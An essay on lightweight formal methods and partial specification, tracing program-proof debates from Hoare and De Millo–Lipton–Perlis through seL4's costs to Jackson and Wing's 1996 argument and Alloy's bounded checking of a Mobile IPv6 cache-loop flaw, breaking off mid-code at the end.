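# Lightweight Formal Methods and Partial Specification

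## What full verification promised and what it cost

Formal methods are techniques for describing computer systems in mathematical language and checking the descriptions by calculation. Engineers use them to find errors in a design, and sometimes to prove that a program has no errors of a given kind. Their most ambitious form is full verification, a mathematical proof that a whole implementation meets a complete specification. In 1996, the computer scientists Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing argued for lightweight formal methods, an alternative that takes less work. Engineers specify only the risky parts of a design and have a computer search them for errors. The proposal was a retreat from full verification, which became a goal in the late 1960s but which no team achieved for a general-purpose operating-system kernel until 2009.

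### The basic ideas in a folder tree

On a computer disk, the root folder sits at the top, and every other folder sits directly inside one parent. A user can create an empty folder, or move any folder except the root into another one. The designer's one rule is that no folder may contain itself, directly or through a chain of other folders.

A formal specification describes what a system does or must do in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Here it can start from a relation, *contains*, the set of all pairs (f, g) where g sits directly inside f. A second relation, *contains⁺*, is the set of all pairs connected by a chain of one or more such steps. The rule then becomes that, for every folder f, the pair (f, f) is not in *contains⁺*. A state of the system is one complete arrangement of folders, and an invariant is a property that must hold in every state the system can reach.

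The specification also has to describe the operations. Suppose the designer lets a user move f into g whenever f and g are different folders. A user creates A in the root, creates B in A, then moves A into B. The move is allowed because the folders are different, so A is now in B and B is in A. Neither can be reached from the root any more, and the user has lost both. A concrete sequence of steps that ends in a violation, like this one, is called a counterexample.

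Model checking finds counterexamples automatically. The engineer writes a model, which is a simplified formal description of the design. Starting from the initial state, the tool tries every operation in each state it reaches until it finds no new states. The difficulty is the number of states. Two folders below the root can form 3 different trees, but ten can form 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion.

A proof avoids the counting. Suppose the designer repairs the operation so that f may move into g only if g is neither f itself nor anywhere inside f. Assume that the invariant holds before a move. The move adds one link, from g down to f, so any new loop must include that link and return from f down to g along existing links. That would require g to have been f, or inside f, before the move, and the repaired operation rules out both cases. Creating an empty folder cannot close a loop either, and the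 starting state has none. The invariant therefore holds in every reachable state, for any number of folders.

A sound analysis never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. The proof above is sound, but a search of small cases is unsound if someone treats the absence of a counterexample as proof for all folder trees. Suppose a partly repaired operation blocks moving f into g only when g is f or is *directly* inside f. A search with two folders below the root finds no error. With three, it finds that A can be moved into C when B is in A and C is in B.

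All of this concerns the description, and the code of a real file system might still get the move wrong. Wing (1990), in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, defined a program as correct with respect to a given specification if it satisfies that specification, so a program can't be correct without reference to one. Wing also observed that specifiers usually have to work with incomplete specifications, and asked only that the gaps be intentional. The folder rule is a partial specification in this sense, since it leaves out file names, sizes and permissions on purpose.

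### Floyd, Hoare and the aim of proving programs

Leroy (2021), in the lecture *How can we reason about software?*, traced reasoning about program text to articles by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Floyd attached assertions to the points of a flowchart. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied this approach to program text and introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R is true when Q finishes. Each kind of statement has its own rule. The rule for loops uses an assertion P that every round preserves. If P is true before the loop starts, it is still true when the loop ends, and the loop's condition is then false.

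Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

The assertion is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so r + y × q stays the same. When the loop ends, r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. The full proof takes twelve formal lines for a program of four assignments, and Hoare called it "excessively tedious". It also doesn't show that the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop never ends, and the theorem is still true because the notation covers only programs that finish.

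Hoare argued that once someone had proved the program, its compiler and the computer's hardware correct, users could predict the results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He also made an economic argument. Testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, and he expected the rising cost of errors to make proof worthwhile, but not until proof techniques were much stronger.

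### The objection of 1979

Ten years later nobody had verified a working production system, and *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that nobody would. It held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it. Publication alone is not enough, since Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Program proofs, the paper argued, can never gain acceptance this way because they are long and shallow and no colleague will read them.

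Two further objections do not depend on this view of mathematics. The wish behind a program is informal and the specification is formal, so no proof can cover the step from one to the other. Real specifications are also huge and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think a proof would carry over to a program that differed by a single line. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as bridge engineers do, rather than perfection.

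The journal printed the replies that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Leslie Lamport, who later designed the specification language TLA+, compared programmers who only test to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University answered the complaint that proofs are unreadable by saying that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler. Maurer conceded the objection about the informal step, agreeing that a proof can establish that a program meets its specification but not that the specification is what users wanted, and that errors in the specification are more common in practice. Program proof had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive", at about $10,000 for a two-page program that writes checks.

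Maurer's compiler argument has held up well. Vardi, in *Program Verification*, agreed with the critics that proofs need a social process, but pointed out that with a modern proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, only the assistant's small logical core needs that process. Once people have scrutinised the core, they do not have to read the proofs. The gap between what people want and what they specify never closed, and Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, listed it among the permanent limits of verification. He also called setting proof against testing a basic mistake. Lamport, in a later note on the *Letter to the Editor*, complained that the 1979 paper had offered a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

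Lightweight formal methods take a middle position, which rests on a kind of claim that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis anticipated in their answer to the letters. They wrote that anyone claiming that an imperfect or unfinished proof helps to locate errors needed evidence, and that no objective evidence showed verification to be as effective as even ad hoc testing.

### The position by the mid-1990s

By then the field had good languages and good automatic tools, but mostly for different problems. The notations Z and VDM describe a system's state with sets, relations and functions, and each operation by what must be true before and after it. Either can easily describe a folder tree. In *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, Hall (1990) reported on a set of software-engineering tools that the British company Praxis had specified in Z. The specification ran to about 340 pages and defined some 280 operations,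 and the team proved nothing about it. Hall thought it was well worth the effort because writing it forced the team to make decisions explicit, such as what happens to a task when a user deletes the last document it produces. In the specification the task disappears too, but an informal description would probably have left the programmer to decide.

Clarke, Wing and colleagues (1996) recalled in their survey *Formal Methods* that earlier formal methods tools had been inadequate or too hard to use. Proof assistants could handle infinite state spaces, but a person had to guide them, and the work was slow and often error-prone. Two specialists in machine proof and one chip designer needed about nine weeks to prove the code correct for a single operation, floating-point division, on an AMD processor. Another team specified 108 of the 209 instructions on an avionics processor and verified the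 code for 11.

Model checking needed no such guidance. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson developed it in the early 1980s, as did Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently. A compact way of storing sets of states later made it possible to check some systems with 10¹²⁰ reachable states. In 1992 Clarke's group found previously undetected errors in Futurebus+, a published standard for keeping the memory caches of several processors consistent. A Stanford group checked a similar standard the same year. The full model was too large to check, so the group searched only small instances. They still found several errors in the protocol, which engineers had already discussed at length, simulated and built.

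Clarke and colleagues listed among the method's advantages that these checks did not need a complete specification. Within five hours, a verification team at Bell Labs in Madrid wrote down and checked six properties of a communications circuit that its designers considered almost finished. Five properties held, but the sixth failed and exposed a bug that many hours of simulation had missed.

Hardware suited the method because a circuit has a fixed number of parts and mistakes in silicon are expensive. Some estimates put the cost of the division bug in Intel's Pentium chip at $500 million, according to Clarke and Kurshan (1996), in *Computer-aided verification*. Vardi described model checking as a different "price point". It checks chosen properties instead of a whole program, and it takes less human effort because the machine does more of the work. Software was harder to check this way because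 its data structures can grow without limit, and because notations built for automatic checking mostly handled simple values such as integers, not the sets and relations of Z.

### The price of one verified kernel

The best measurement of what full verification costs came later, from seL4. This is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor, and people had been trying to verify operating systems since the 1970s, as Gerwin Klein of the seL4 team recalled in *Correct OS kernel?*. In 2009 the team, based in Sydney, completed a proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the team's own account, has these figures for that date:

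| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 lines of assembly code |
| Verified part | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, written by hand and checked by machine |
| Total effort, including design and coding | about 25 person-years |
| Team's estimate for doing it again | under 10 person-years |

That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C. The proof took about 20 of the 25 person-years, including work on tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took just over two. In the larger of the proof's two stages, about 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants. This was the same kind of work as the folder argument above, but with more than 150 invariants, many of which depended on one another.

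The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and student projects before the main verification of that code began and 144 during it. This is some of the evidence the critics had asked for in 1979, but it isn't a fair comparison with testing, since nobody spent 20 person-years on tests. Proof does better in a comparison with other high-assurance software. By an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, a traditional high-level security certification would have cost about $8.7 million and, in the view of Trustworthy Systems, given less assurance.

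In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein and colleagues (2014) extended the 2009 guarantee to the kernel's binary code, so users no longer have to trust the C compiler. They also proved that the kernel can stop one program from reading or altering another's data. The confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months, including 18.5 to change the specification and repair the earlier proof to match. Those 18.5 person-months were less than a tenth of the original effort, which is closer to what Maurer had predicted than to the view of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who had expected a changed program to be as hard to verify as a new one. Even so, a year and a half of skilled work is a lot for one change.

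By 2015 the seL4 proof files had reached about 500,000 lines. In *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, Gernot Heiser (2016) estimated that seL4 cost two to three times as much as ordinary software without strong assurance, and attributed the remaining difference mainly to human labour. AI systems that write proofs have since begun to replace that labour. The 2014 proof by Klein and colleagues also assumed that the hardware was correct. None of its models included time, so it could not rule out one program learning another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

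## The 1996 argument for partial specification and the replies to it

In April 1996 the magazine *Computer* printed a fifteen-page roundtable on formal methods by sixteen authors. Its organiser, Saiedian (1996), noted in *An Invitation to Formal Methods* that a large share of practitioners still thought formal methods irrelevant to their daily work, and asked the contributors whether the notation, the cost, the lack of tools or programmers' education was to blame. Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing, both then at Carnegie Mellon University, answered that formal methods attempted too much.

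### The argument from cost

In *Lightweight formal methods*, Jackson and Wing began with the benefits of formal methods that an engineer could get more easily in other ways. Anyone can think precisely about sets and functions without learning Z, and a notation's clarity owes more to its syntax than to exact mathematical meaning. Mechanical analysis is the only benefit unique to formal approaches. Informal notations allow some checking, but most can't express behaviour, so the checks apply only to the description, not to the system it describes. For example, a tool could check that every box in a diagram of the folder tree has a label, but not whether moving a folder can create a loop.

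The rest of Jackson and Wing's argument is about money. They wrote that decades of interactive theorem proving had shown that proof costs about ten times as much as specification, and that specification alone is often beyond a project's budget. They gave no supporting figures. In the later seL4 project, proof took nearly ten times as much effort as design and coding, which is roughly consistent with their ratio, although coding is not the same work as specification.

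Each of these two claims implies a different remedy. If a specification takes one unit of effort and the proof takes ten, automating the proof removes most of the work, but a project that can't spare the first unit still gets nothing. Jackson and Wing therefore asked for automatic analysis and for specifications that take much less effort to write. They saw no reason for industry to adopt formal methods until the benefits came immediately, without a further large investment.

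For everyday software, Jackson and Wing aimed to find serious errors in specifications and designs while they were still cheap to fix. They called the cost of full verification prohibitive "except in safety-critical work". That exception makes their argument about cost rather than what proof can achieve, so the argument weakens as proof gets cheaper. Where a failure can kill people, a proof may be worth its cost, and they did not claim that partial methods are enough there.

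### Four kinds of partiality

Partiality in language means accepting a notation that can express less. Jackson and Wing thought it a mistake to treat Z as a general mathematical notation, because a tool can't analyse everything such a notation can express. Alloy, the language Jackson built later, leaves out features such as sets of sets. Jackson (2019), in *Alloy*, defended the restriction by pointing out that relational databases have flourished under a similar one. Still, the restriction prevents Alloy's standard tool from searching for a program that behaves correctly in every state. Such problems need an extended version of the tool.

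Partiality in modelling means choosing which details to describe. Jackson and Wing wanted engineers to know before they started what a specification was for, which risks it should reduce and where it would fall short. They compared the result to a surgical laser, which produces less power than a light bulb but uses it more efficiently. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the right part of the system to specify in advance. Jackson's *Micromodels of Software* contrasts micromodels with type checking, which applies a small amount of specification evenly across a whole program and removes many small errors. A micromodel covers one crucial aspect of the program in depth, with almost no effort spent on the rest.

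The third kind is partial analysis. Any language expressive enough for general software design is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every statement in it. An automatic tool must therefore sometimes miss errors, raise false alarms or fail to answer. Jackson and Wing chose to give up finding proofs because most specifications contain errors, so a tool that reliably finds errors will be useful more often than one that confirms correct designs. Engineers get answers without having to guide a proof, but the design may still be wrong if the search finds no errors.

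Partiality in composition follows from the other choices, since a large system needs several partial specifications. Suppose one describes the folder tree and another requires each folder to inherit its parent's permissions. Moving a folder then changes who can read it, but a reader can't see this from either specification alone. Separate specifications are easier to write, but somebody has to check that they agree. Jackson and Wing admitted that nobody understood well how to do this, because partial specifications overlap instead of fitting together like parts of a whole.

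### Whether the search is only testing

Jackson and Wing expected critics to say that partial analysis is just testing, since neither can show that errors are absent. They replied that testing's more serious flaw is that it misses bugs that are present, because it samples only a tiny proportion of the cases. They wrote that a model checker exhausting an enormous state space finds bugs much more reliably.

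Jackson (2017), in *The Alloyed Joys of Software Engineering Research*, describes a telephone design with five users, five calls and five devices. It has 25 possible user–call pairs and 25 user–device pairs, each present or absent, which gives 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. Nobody writes that many tests, so testing can only sample the states. Automatically generated tests can also miss much of the code. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* cites a study of one generator, a proven bug-finder, that reached only 43% of the blocks of code in a .NET component and 36% of the branches.

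But the two techniques examine different things. In *Acceptance of Formal Methods*, from the same roundtable, Dill and Rushby (1996) described how hardware engineers shrink a design before checking it. A protocol that keeps processor caches consistent still has many millions of states when cut down to four processors, one cache line and two data values. A model checker can cover all of them, while simulation covers the full-sized system only sparsely. Dill and Rushby concluded that each technique misses some bugs, but that the formal one often finds bugs that simulation does not. Their examples included errors in the Futurebus+ standard.

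Jackson and Wing's reply succeeds against the claim that searching small cases is no better than testing, at least for design errors. How much better it is depends on how many errors show up in small cases, and they offered no data on that. They also didn't mention that tests run the actual program, and so can catch coding mistakes that no search of the model could find.

Dill and Rushby had evidence that looking for bugs is worthwhile. Ten large companies, including Intel and IBM, had set up formal verification groups, many of which began by finding subtle errors that months of simulation had missed. A tool that finds a bug impresses engineers more than one that approves a finished design, and a manager can put a price on each bug. Dill and Rushby expected similar success only in selected software applications, because hardware mistakes are expensive and hardware has no pointers or potentially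 unbounded loops and reuses a small number of design elements.

### A guarantee about less, or no guarantee

In the 2017 keynote, Jackson summarised the contrast on one slide. Traditional formal methods use a full model of behaviour and an analysis to show that there are no bugs, while lightweight ones use a model of a critical aspect and an analysis to find bugs. The two differ in the scope of the model and the goal of the analysis, and an engineer can change either without the other.

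| | Analysis covers every case | Analysis covers only some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Full verification, as for seL4's C code | Errors found anywhere in the specified behaviour, but no guarantee |
| A few chosen properties | A guarantee about those properties, as in the proof that the repaired folder move never creates a loop | Errors found in those properties, but no guarantee, as in the search with two folders |

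The word "partial" can mean specifying only some properties or searching only some cases, which hides an important difference. An analysis can still guarantee the few properties that are specified, but not if it searches only some of the cases, however many properties the specification contains.

Jackson's essay on dependable software shows why partial specification matters in critical work. A radiotherapy machine may sometimes be unavailable, but it must never give a patient an overdose. An online shop may display the wrong advertisements, but it must never bill the wrong amount. Developers can therefore concentrate on a few critical properties, but their argument for those properties must be sound, with no gaps for a certifier to fill by intuition. Jackson relied on the weakness of testing, which the 1996 text had played down. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, a rate no hospital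 would accept, the chance that n random tests all pass is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% only after about 4,600 tests. Jackson put the requirement at about 5,000.

A guarantee about a few properties also depends on whether the engineer leaves out constraints or operations. In a logical specification, everything that the constraints don't forbid remains possible. Jackson's 2019 article describes a model of web browsers that does not require every request to receive a response. The model therefore allows more behaviour than a browser in which every request gets one, and a property that holds for all the allowed behaviour also holds for that browser. Leaving out an operation makes the model allow less behaviour than the real system. If a file system can also restore folders from a backup but the model omits this, a proof about moves doesn't rule out loops that a restore might create.

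Checking a single property can require a model of a large part of the system. Jackson criticised Common Criteria, a security certification scheme, for examining only the security functions, because many attacks exploit loopholes in functions that nobody thought relevant to security.

The specified property can also be the wrong one. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw aquaplaned on a wet runway, so its wheels did not turn. The designers had specified that reverse thrust should stay disabled unless the wheels were turning, which they took as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The software followed this specification and the aircraft still overran the runway, so proving the property would not have helped.

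### The case for specifying the whole system

The roundtable's contributors may have agreed more than its title suggests. Bacioiu (1998), in the student course notes *Assigned Readings*, recorded that most of them wanted lighter methods, better training and formal methods used only where they made economic sense. The best-developed alternative to partial specification is what Anthony Hall of Praxis calls correctness by construction. Hall also contributed in 1996 and set out the case at greater length in the following decade. In his approach, a team specifies the system's behaviour formally from the start, designs and codes in notations that tools can check, and looks for errors at every step.

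Hall's main argument challenges the claim that only mechanical analysis is unique to formal approaches. In *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* (2007), Hall repeated the point from 1990 that writing a specification is valuable in itself, because it forces decisions before coding starts. A complete specification must cover the error cases, which informal descriptions often omit, and leaves no room for vague summaries that hide complexity. A partial specification gives up this benefit wherever it omits something, and the engineer who chooses what to omit may not know where the expensive mistake is. Jackson and Wing could answer that careful mathematics raises the same questions without a formal language. That is true in principle, but Hall is concerned with what people do when nothing forces them to be complete.

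Hall reported that one Praxis project had 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code, against 1.05 for organisations at the highest level of a standard scale of process maturity and 7.5 for those at the lowest. He said the work cost no more than conventional development. On one project, the team caught 57 specification errors at the architecture stage, and one other reached operation.

Those figures are very good, but they compare different organisations building different products. Praxis also combined formal specification with a safer programming language and a disciplined process, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a complete specification.

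In *Software Verification and Software Engineering*, a 2005 talk to program verification researchers, Hall (2008) complained that checking tools encourage people to write code first and look for mistakes afterwards. Microsoft recommended running its checker for device drivers near the end of development. When Praxis ran its own analysis tool on code written without the tool in mind, the company mainly learned that the code was full of errors. Hall's objection to checking code late is fair, but Jackson and Wing wanted to analyse designs early. In the discussion after the talk, Richard Bornat said that people could have raised the same objections to compilers forty years before. Compilers had a massive effect even though they didn't cure bad design either.

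Hall wanted a broad specification but accepted partial analysis of it. The 2007 paper calls complete analysis infeasible for large specifications and proving programs correct an impossible goal. The talk to verification researchers gives the example of a smart card with proven cryptography. Paul Kocher could still extract its key by measuring the processor's power consumption, because the proof did not include the assumption that nobody would do so. Jackson (2005), in *6.894 introduction*, even listed Praxis among the examples of lightweight formal methods. How much of a system to specify remains in dispute, and I would not expect the same answer for a web page and an air-traffic system.

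Other critics doubted the benefits of formal methods more generally. A month before the roundtable, Hoare's *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) credited the reliability of existing software to design reviews, targeted tests and the steady removal of errors from products in use. Any formal method, lightweight or not, has to improve on these practices. Parnas, another of the roundtable's contributors, argued in *The Use of Mathematics in Software Development* (2011) that the drastic improvement in quality and cost that researchers had predicted for decades never came.

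### How Jackson restated the argument

Jackson's reasons later changed. The 1996 text relied on the savings from catching errors early, but Jackson and Rinard questioned that justification in *Software Analysis* (2000). They suggested that few software bugs are serious enough to stop a project and that subtle ones are cheap to fix. They thought the main cost came from flawed design, so analysis should help engineers simplify.

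In *Software Abstractions* (2012), the revised edition of his book on Alloy, Jackson offered "agile modeling" as another name for the approach. In the introduction, he praises Praxis and attributes the rarity of formal specification to intimidating notation and, more fundamentally, to weak tools. Alloy keeps the precise notation but replaces proof with an automatic search of a finite space, often containing billions of cases or more. The user writes no test cases, only a property that is usually about as short as one test.

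By 2019 Jackson had raised the estimate of how much effort proof takes, writing that theorem provers often require orders of magnitude more effort than the formal design itself. He added that they help least when the property is false, as it usually is in design work, because a failed proof attempt produces no counterexample.

In the same article, Jackson also argued that verification is often overrated as a way to prevent failure, because most designs fail on requirements that nobody had thought to write down. Simulation, in which the tool generates examples of whatever the model allows, can expose some of these missing requirements. Jackson admitted underestimating simulation when developing Alloy. This view is closer to Hall's than the 1996 text was, since Jackson now saw much of the value in questions that the designer had not thought to ask. Unlike in Hall's view, however, a tool prompts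 these questions, and the model can still be very incomplete.

Making specification easy proved harder than automating analysis. In the 2017 keynote, Jackson said that specifications in Alloy's style were harder to learn than expected and even harder to debug. He also said that most programmers could not draw a basic diagram of the entities in a system and the relationships between them.

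## How Alloy checks a design within a bound

In 1992 Jackson saw Ken McMillan demonstrate SMV, a model checker that could search a billion states in seconds without help from the user. Z had no widely used tool that did more than format the text and check types. In the *Preface* to *Software Abstractions*, Jackson recalled wondering whether a language like Z could have SMV's automation. This led to Nitpick in 1995 and its successor, Alloy, in 1999. Both tools search for a counterexample among all the cases up to a certain size. The user sets this size, called the scope, by choosing the maximum number of objects of each kind.

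An early study, *A Nitpick Analysis of Mobile IPv6* (Jackson, Ng and Wing, 1997), applied the whole method to an internet standard. It specified one small part of the protocol, and Nitpick found a flaw that can occur with only two computers.

### Forwarding pointers as a relation

Mobile IPv6 lets a laptop receive messages at one permanent address while it moves between networks. On each network the laptop, or mobile host, attaches to a router. When it moves on, it sends its previous router a binding update, a message giving its new location. The router stores the location in a cache and forwards later messages there until the entry expires.

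This can go wrong if router A forwards the laptop's messages to B while B forwards them to A. The messages then travel in a circle, using up network capacity, and never arrive. Jackson and colleagues checked whether the June 1996 draft standard ruled out such loops.

Their model has one mobile host and treats all the fixed machines alike, as hosts. The relation *caches* contains the pair (a, b) when host a's entry gives b as the mobile host's location. Its transitive closure, caches⁺, also includes the longer routes, just as *contains⁺* includes chains of folders, so the property "no loops" becomes:

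```
caches+ & Id = {}
```

Id is the identity relation, which pairs every host with itself. The symbol & means the pairs that two relations share, and {} is the empty relation.

No machine in the network stores all of *caches*, let alone its closure. David Johnson, the protocol's principal designer, complained that this global view clashed with his intuitions, which followed how the protocol operates. But Jackson and colleagues thought the change of viewpoint was what exposed the flaw.

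### Checking each operation

Nitpick's input language, NP, is a subset of Z. The model has two operations. In the first, the mobile host arrives at a new host and sends an update to the previous one. In the second, an update reaches its destination, and the recipient replaces its cache entry with the location in the update. Both operations also advance a clock and delete expired entries.

For each operation, Nitpick checks the claim that if the caches have no loop before the operation, they have none afterwards. It searches for a counterexample, which would be a single step from a state without a loop to a state with one.

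Jackson and colleagues set the scope at three hosts, one message and three timestamps. Two hosts can already form a loop, but a third allows less trivial cases. One message is enough because each operation handles only one. Three timestamps are needed because every operation moves the clock forward. With only two, the clock would reach the last one and every entry would expire. No loop could then form, so the claim would pass for a reason unrelated to the protocol.

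The claim about arrivals passed in 49 seconds. Here a short argument extends the result to any number of hosts, since an arrival can only delete cache entries, and deleting entries never creates a loop. The claim about updates failed. In five minutes Nitpick found 960 counterexamples and printed this one:

| | Before the update arrives | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time | t0 | t1 |
| Mobile host's location | h1 | h1 |
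| Message | to h0, giving the location as h1 | unchanged |
| Cache entries | h1 → h0 | h1 → h0 and h0 → h1 |

Both entries last until t2, so at t1 each host forwards the mobile host's messages to the other. The starting state is odd because h1 forwards messages to h0 even though the mobile host is at h1. Jackson and colleagues worked out how this could happen. The mobile host had earlier moved from h1 to h0 and sent h1 an update, so h1 began forwarding to h0. It then returned to h1 and sent h0 an update. Once that update arrives, h0 forwards to h1, but h1 still has its old entry.

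### What the designers changed and what the model left out

The draft did not require a mobile host to tell a router that it had come back, and had no message type for doing so. The protocol's version for IPv4, the older internet standard, did have such a message, but the IPv6 designers had apparently left it out to reduce the number of messages. Johnson agreed that the draft's imprecise language allowed the flaw, and a change of wording in the 1997 version suggested a fix.

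The flaw was therefore in the text of the standard. Jackson and colleagues did not examine any program that implemented it. They said it was unclear whether they would have found the flaw without Nitpick, though they expected manual analysis to be tedious and error-prone.

Their model left out acknowledgement messages and the way the protocol wraps one packet inside another, since neither changes a cache entry. It also left out the home agent, a router on the mobile host's home network that forwards messages while the host is away. Jackson and colleagues argued that home agents play no part in cache loops because other machines do not cache the location of a mobile host that is at home. Nitpick could not check this argument, though it may well be right.

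Other simplifications made the model more permissive than the protocol. A real host with a full cache drops its least recently used entry, but in the model any host may drop any entry at any time. As in Jackson's browser model, this extra freedom can't hide a violation. The single clock that all hosts share could hide one, because real machines can only approximate it.

A second specification covered loops among the messages themselves, where one update in transit gives the location as B and another sends B's traffic back. Nitpick found no counterexample with three hosts, three messages and three timestamps. Jackson and colleagues kept the two specifications separate partly to save time, because a complete search at that scope took about a thousand minutes.

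### From listing cases to solving a formula

Nitpick was slow because it built candidate cases explicitly, one after another. A relation over n objects has n² possible pairs, each either present or absent, so there are 2 to the power n² different relations. That is 16 for two objects, 512 for three and 33,554,432 for five. If a model has several relations, their counts multiply.

Nitpick could skip most of this work. If the user declared *caches* as a function, giving each host at most one entry, the tool considered only 64 of the 512 relations over three hosts. In the successful check of arrivals, it examined 122,299 of about 390 billion cases. But each additional object still multiplied the number of possible cases enormously.

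In *Boolean Compilation of Relational Specifications*, Jackson (1998) proposed translating the whole search into one formula whose variables are true or false. Each possible pair in a relation becomes one variable, which is true if the pair is present. Deciding whether any choice of values makes such a formula true is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and programs that do this are SAT solvers.

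A small example shows how this works. Take two hosts and an update telling h0 that the mobile host is at h1. Let c₀₁ mean that h0's entry points to h1 before the update arrives, and define c₀₀, c₁₀ and c₁₁ in the same way. The starting state has no loop if this is true:

```
not c₀₀  and  not c₁₁  and  not (c₀₁ and c₁₀)
```

The update makes h0's entry point to h1 and leaves h1's entry alone. The final state therefore has a loop if this is true:

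```
c₁₀ or c₁₁
```

A counterexample must satisfy both conditions, and a solver can find one without trying all 16 relations. The first condition makes c₁₁ false, so the second can only be true if c₁₀ is true, and then the first makes c₀₁ false. The only solution is the relation in which h1 points to h0 and h0 has no entry, which is how the 1997 counterexample begins. In a full analysis, the host that receives the update and the location in it are also unknown, so they have their own variables.

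Jackson (2000), in *Automating First-Order Relational Logic*, described the version of this translation that Alloy used. It has five steps:

1. Alloy negates the property, because a solution must be a counterexample, and simplifies the result. For instance, a condition that some host has a loop becomes a condition on one unknown host.
2. For the chosen scope, it translates the formula into one with only true-or-false variables. The pairs that two relations share become an "and" of matching variables, and following one relation and then another becomes a form of matrix multiplication.
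3. It rewrites the formula in the standard form that most solvers accept, a list of conditions that must all be true, where each condition is an "or" of variables and negated variables.
4. A SAT solver looks for values that satisfy every condition.
5. If the solver finds some, Alloy translates them back into relations and shows the user the counterexample.

The translated formula has a solution exactly when a counterexample exists within the scope. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the property holds for every case within the scope, though a larger counterexample may still exist.

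No known method solves every large SAT formula quickly, but the formulas that come from real designs are often much easier than the worst case. Jackson reported case studies in which Alloy analysed spaces of 2¹⁰⁰ configurations in seconds. The translation was the difficult part at first, because a naive conversion to the solvers' standard form produced formulas so large that it ran out of memory. Introducing temporary variables for repeated parts kept the formulas smaller, but could also make them harder to solve.

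Because Alloy relied on a separate solver, it improved whenever solvers did. In a 2002 talk, also called *Alloy*, Jackson described progress from 30 bits in 1995 to 1,000 bits in 2002, where each bit is one true-or-false choice. Better solvers, faster computers and improvements to Alloy all contributed.

### Symmetry and the Kodkod engine

Renaming the hosts in a case doesn't change whether it is a counterexample. Within a scope of three hosts, the two-host counterexample therefore has six equivalent versions, since any of the three can be h0 and either of the other two can be h1. Alloy uses symmetry breaking, which adds conditions to the formula that exclude many of the duplicates while keeping at least one version of each case.

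The saving from symmetry breaking grows quickly with the number of interchangeable objects, since five have 120 possible orderings and ten have more than 3.6 million. Some duplicates remain because, as Alcino Cunha explains in lecture slides on Alloy, removing them all would take too much computation. Cunha adds that symmetry breaking also helps the user, who would otherwise have to look through many copies of the same example.

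Alloy 4 gained a new search engine called Kodkod in 2007. In *Kodkod*, Torlak and Jackson (2007) tested it on the pigeonhole problem, which asks whether n pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n − 1 holes. They cannot, but a search that treats the pigeons as different must rule out a huge number of equivalent arrangements. With 50 pigeons and 49 holes, Kodkod took 5 seconds and Alloy 3 took 33. MACE2, which lacks symmetry breaking (a way to skip equivalent arrangements), did not finish within five minutes even with 20 pigeons. The tools differed in other ways too, so symmetry breaking may not explain the whole gap.

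Kodkod also lets users supply any part of the answer they already know. For each relation, the user can list the pairs that must be present and the pairs that may be present. Only pairs on the second list but not the first need a variable. For example, an engineer checking one particular network can supply its layout, so the solver doesn't have to search for it.

The new engine also stores identical parts of a formula only once. For a design in which 24 objects elect a leader, this and other changes cut the number of conditions from 662,188 to 183,484. Smaller formulas were not always faster to solve, however. In one check of a smart-card payment system, the solver MiniSat needed 22 seconds for Kodkod's formula and 4 seconds for Alloy 3's larger one. Current versions of Alloy include an extended Kodkod and several SAT solvers, according to Alloy's *download* page.

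### The Mobile IPv6 property in Alloy

Version 6 of Alloy has built-in notation for change over time, which makes the central part of the 1997 check very short:

```
sig Host { var caches: lone Host }

pred acyclic { no ^caches & iden }

pred update [recipient, location: Host] {
  caches' = caches ++ recipient->location
}

assert updateKeepsAcyclic {
  all disj r, l: Host |
    (acyclic and update[r, l]) implies after acyclic
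}

check updateKeepsAcyclic for 3 but 2 steps
```

The first line introduces a set of hosts. Each has at most one cache entry (`lone`), which may change over time (`var`). The predicate `acyclic` is the property from 1997, where `^` is transitive closure and `iden` is the identity relation. In `update`, the prime refers to the value of *caches* in the next state, and `++` replaces the recipient's entry if it already has one. Under the assertion, for any two different hosts, if there is no loop and one host receives an update naming the other, there must be no loop in the next state. The last line limits the search to at most three hosts and two successive states.

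The assertion is false, and the two-host case from 1997 is a counterexample. This version leaves out the clock, the messages in transit and the mobile host's position, so it allows updates the real protocol would never send. It is a reasonable first attempt, but a counterexample from it needs checking against the fuller description.

IPv4's solution is also easy to express. When the mobile host moves, the host it arrives at deletes its own entry, and the host it left points to the new one:

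```
pred move [old, new: Host] {
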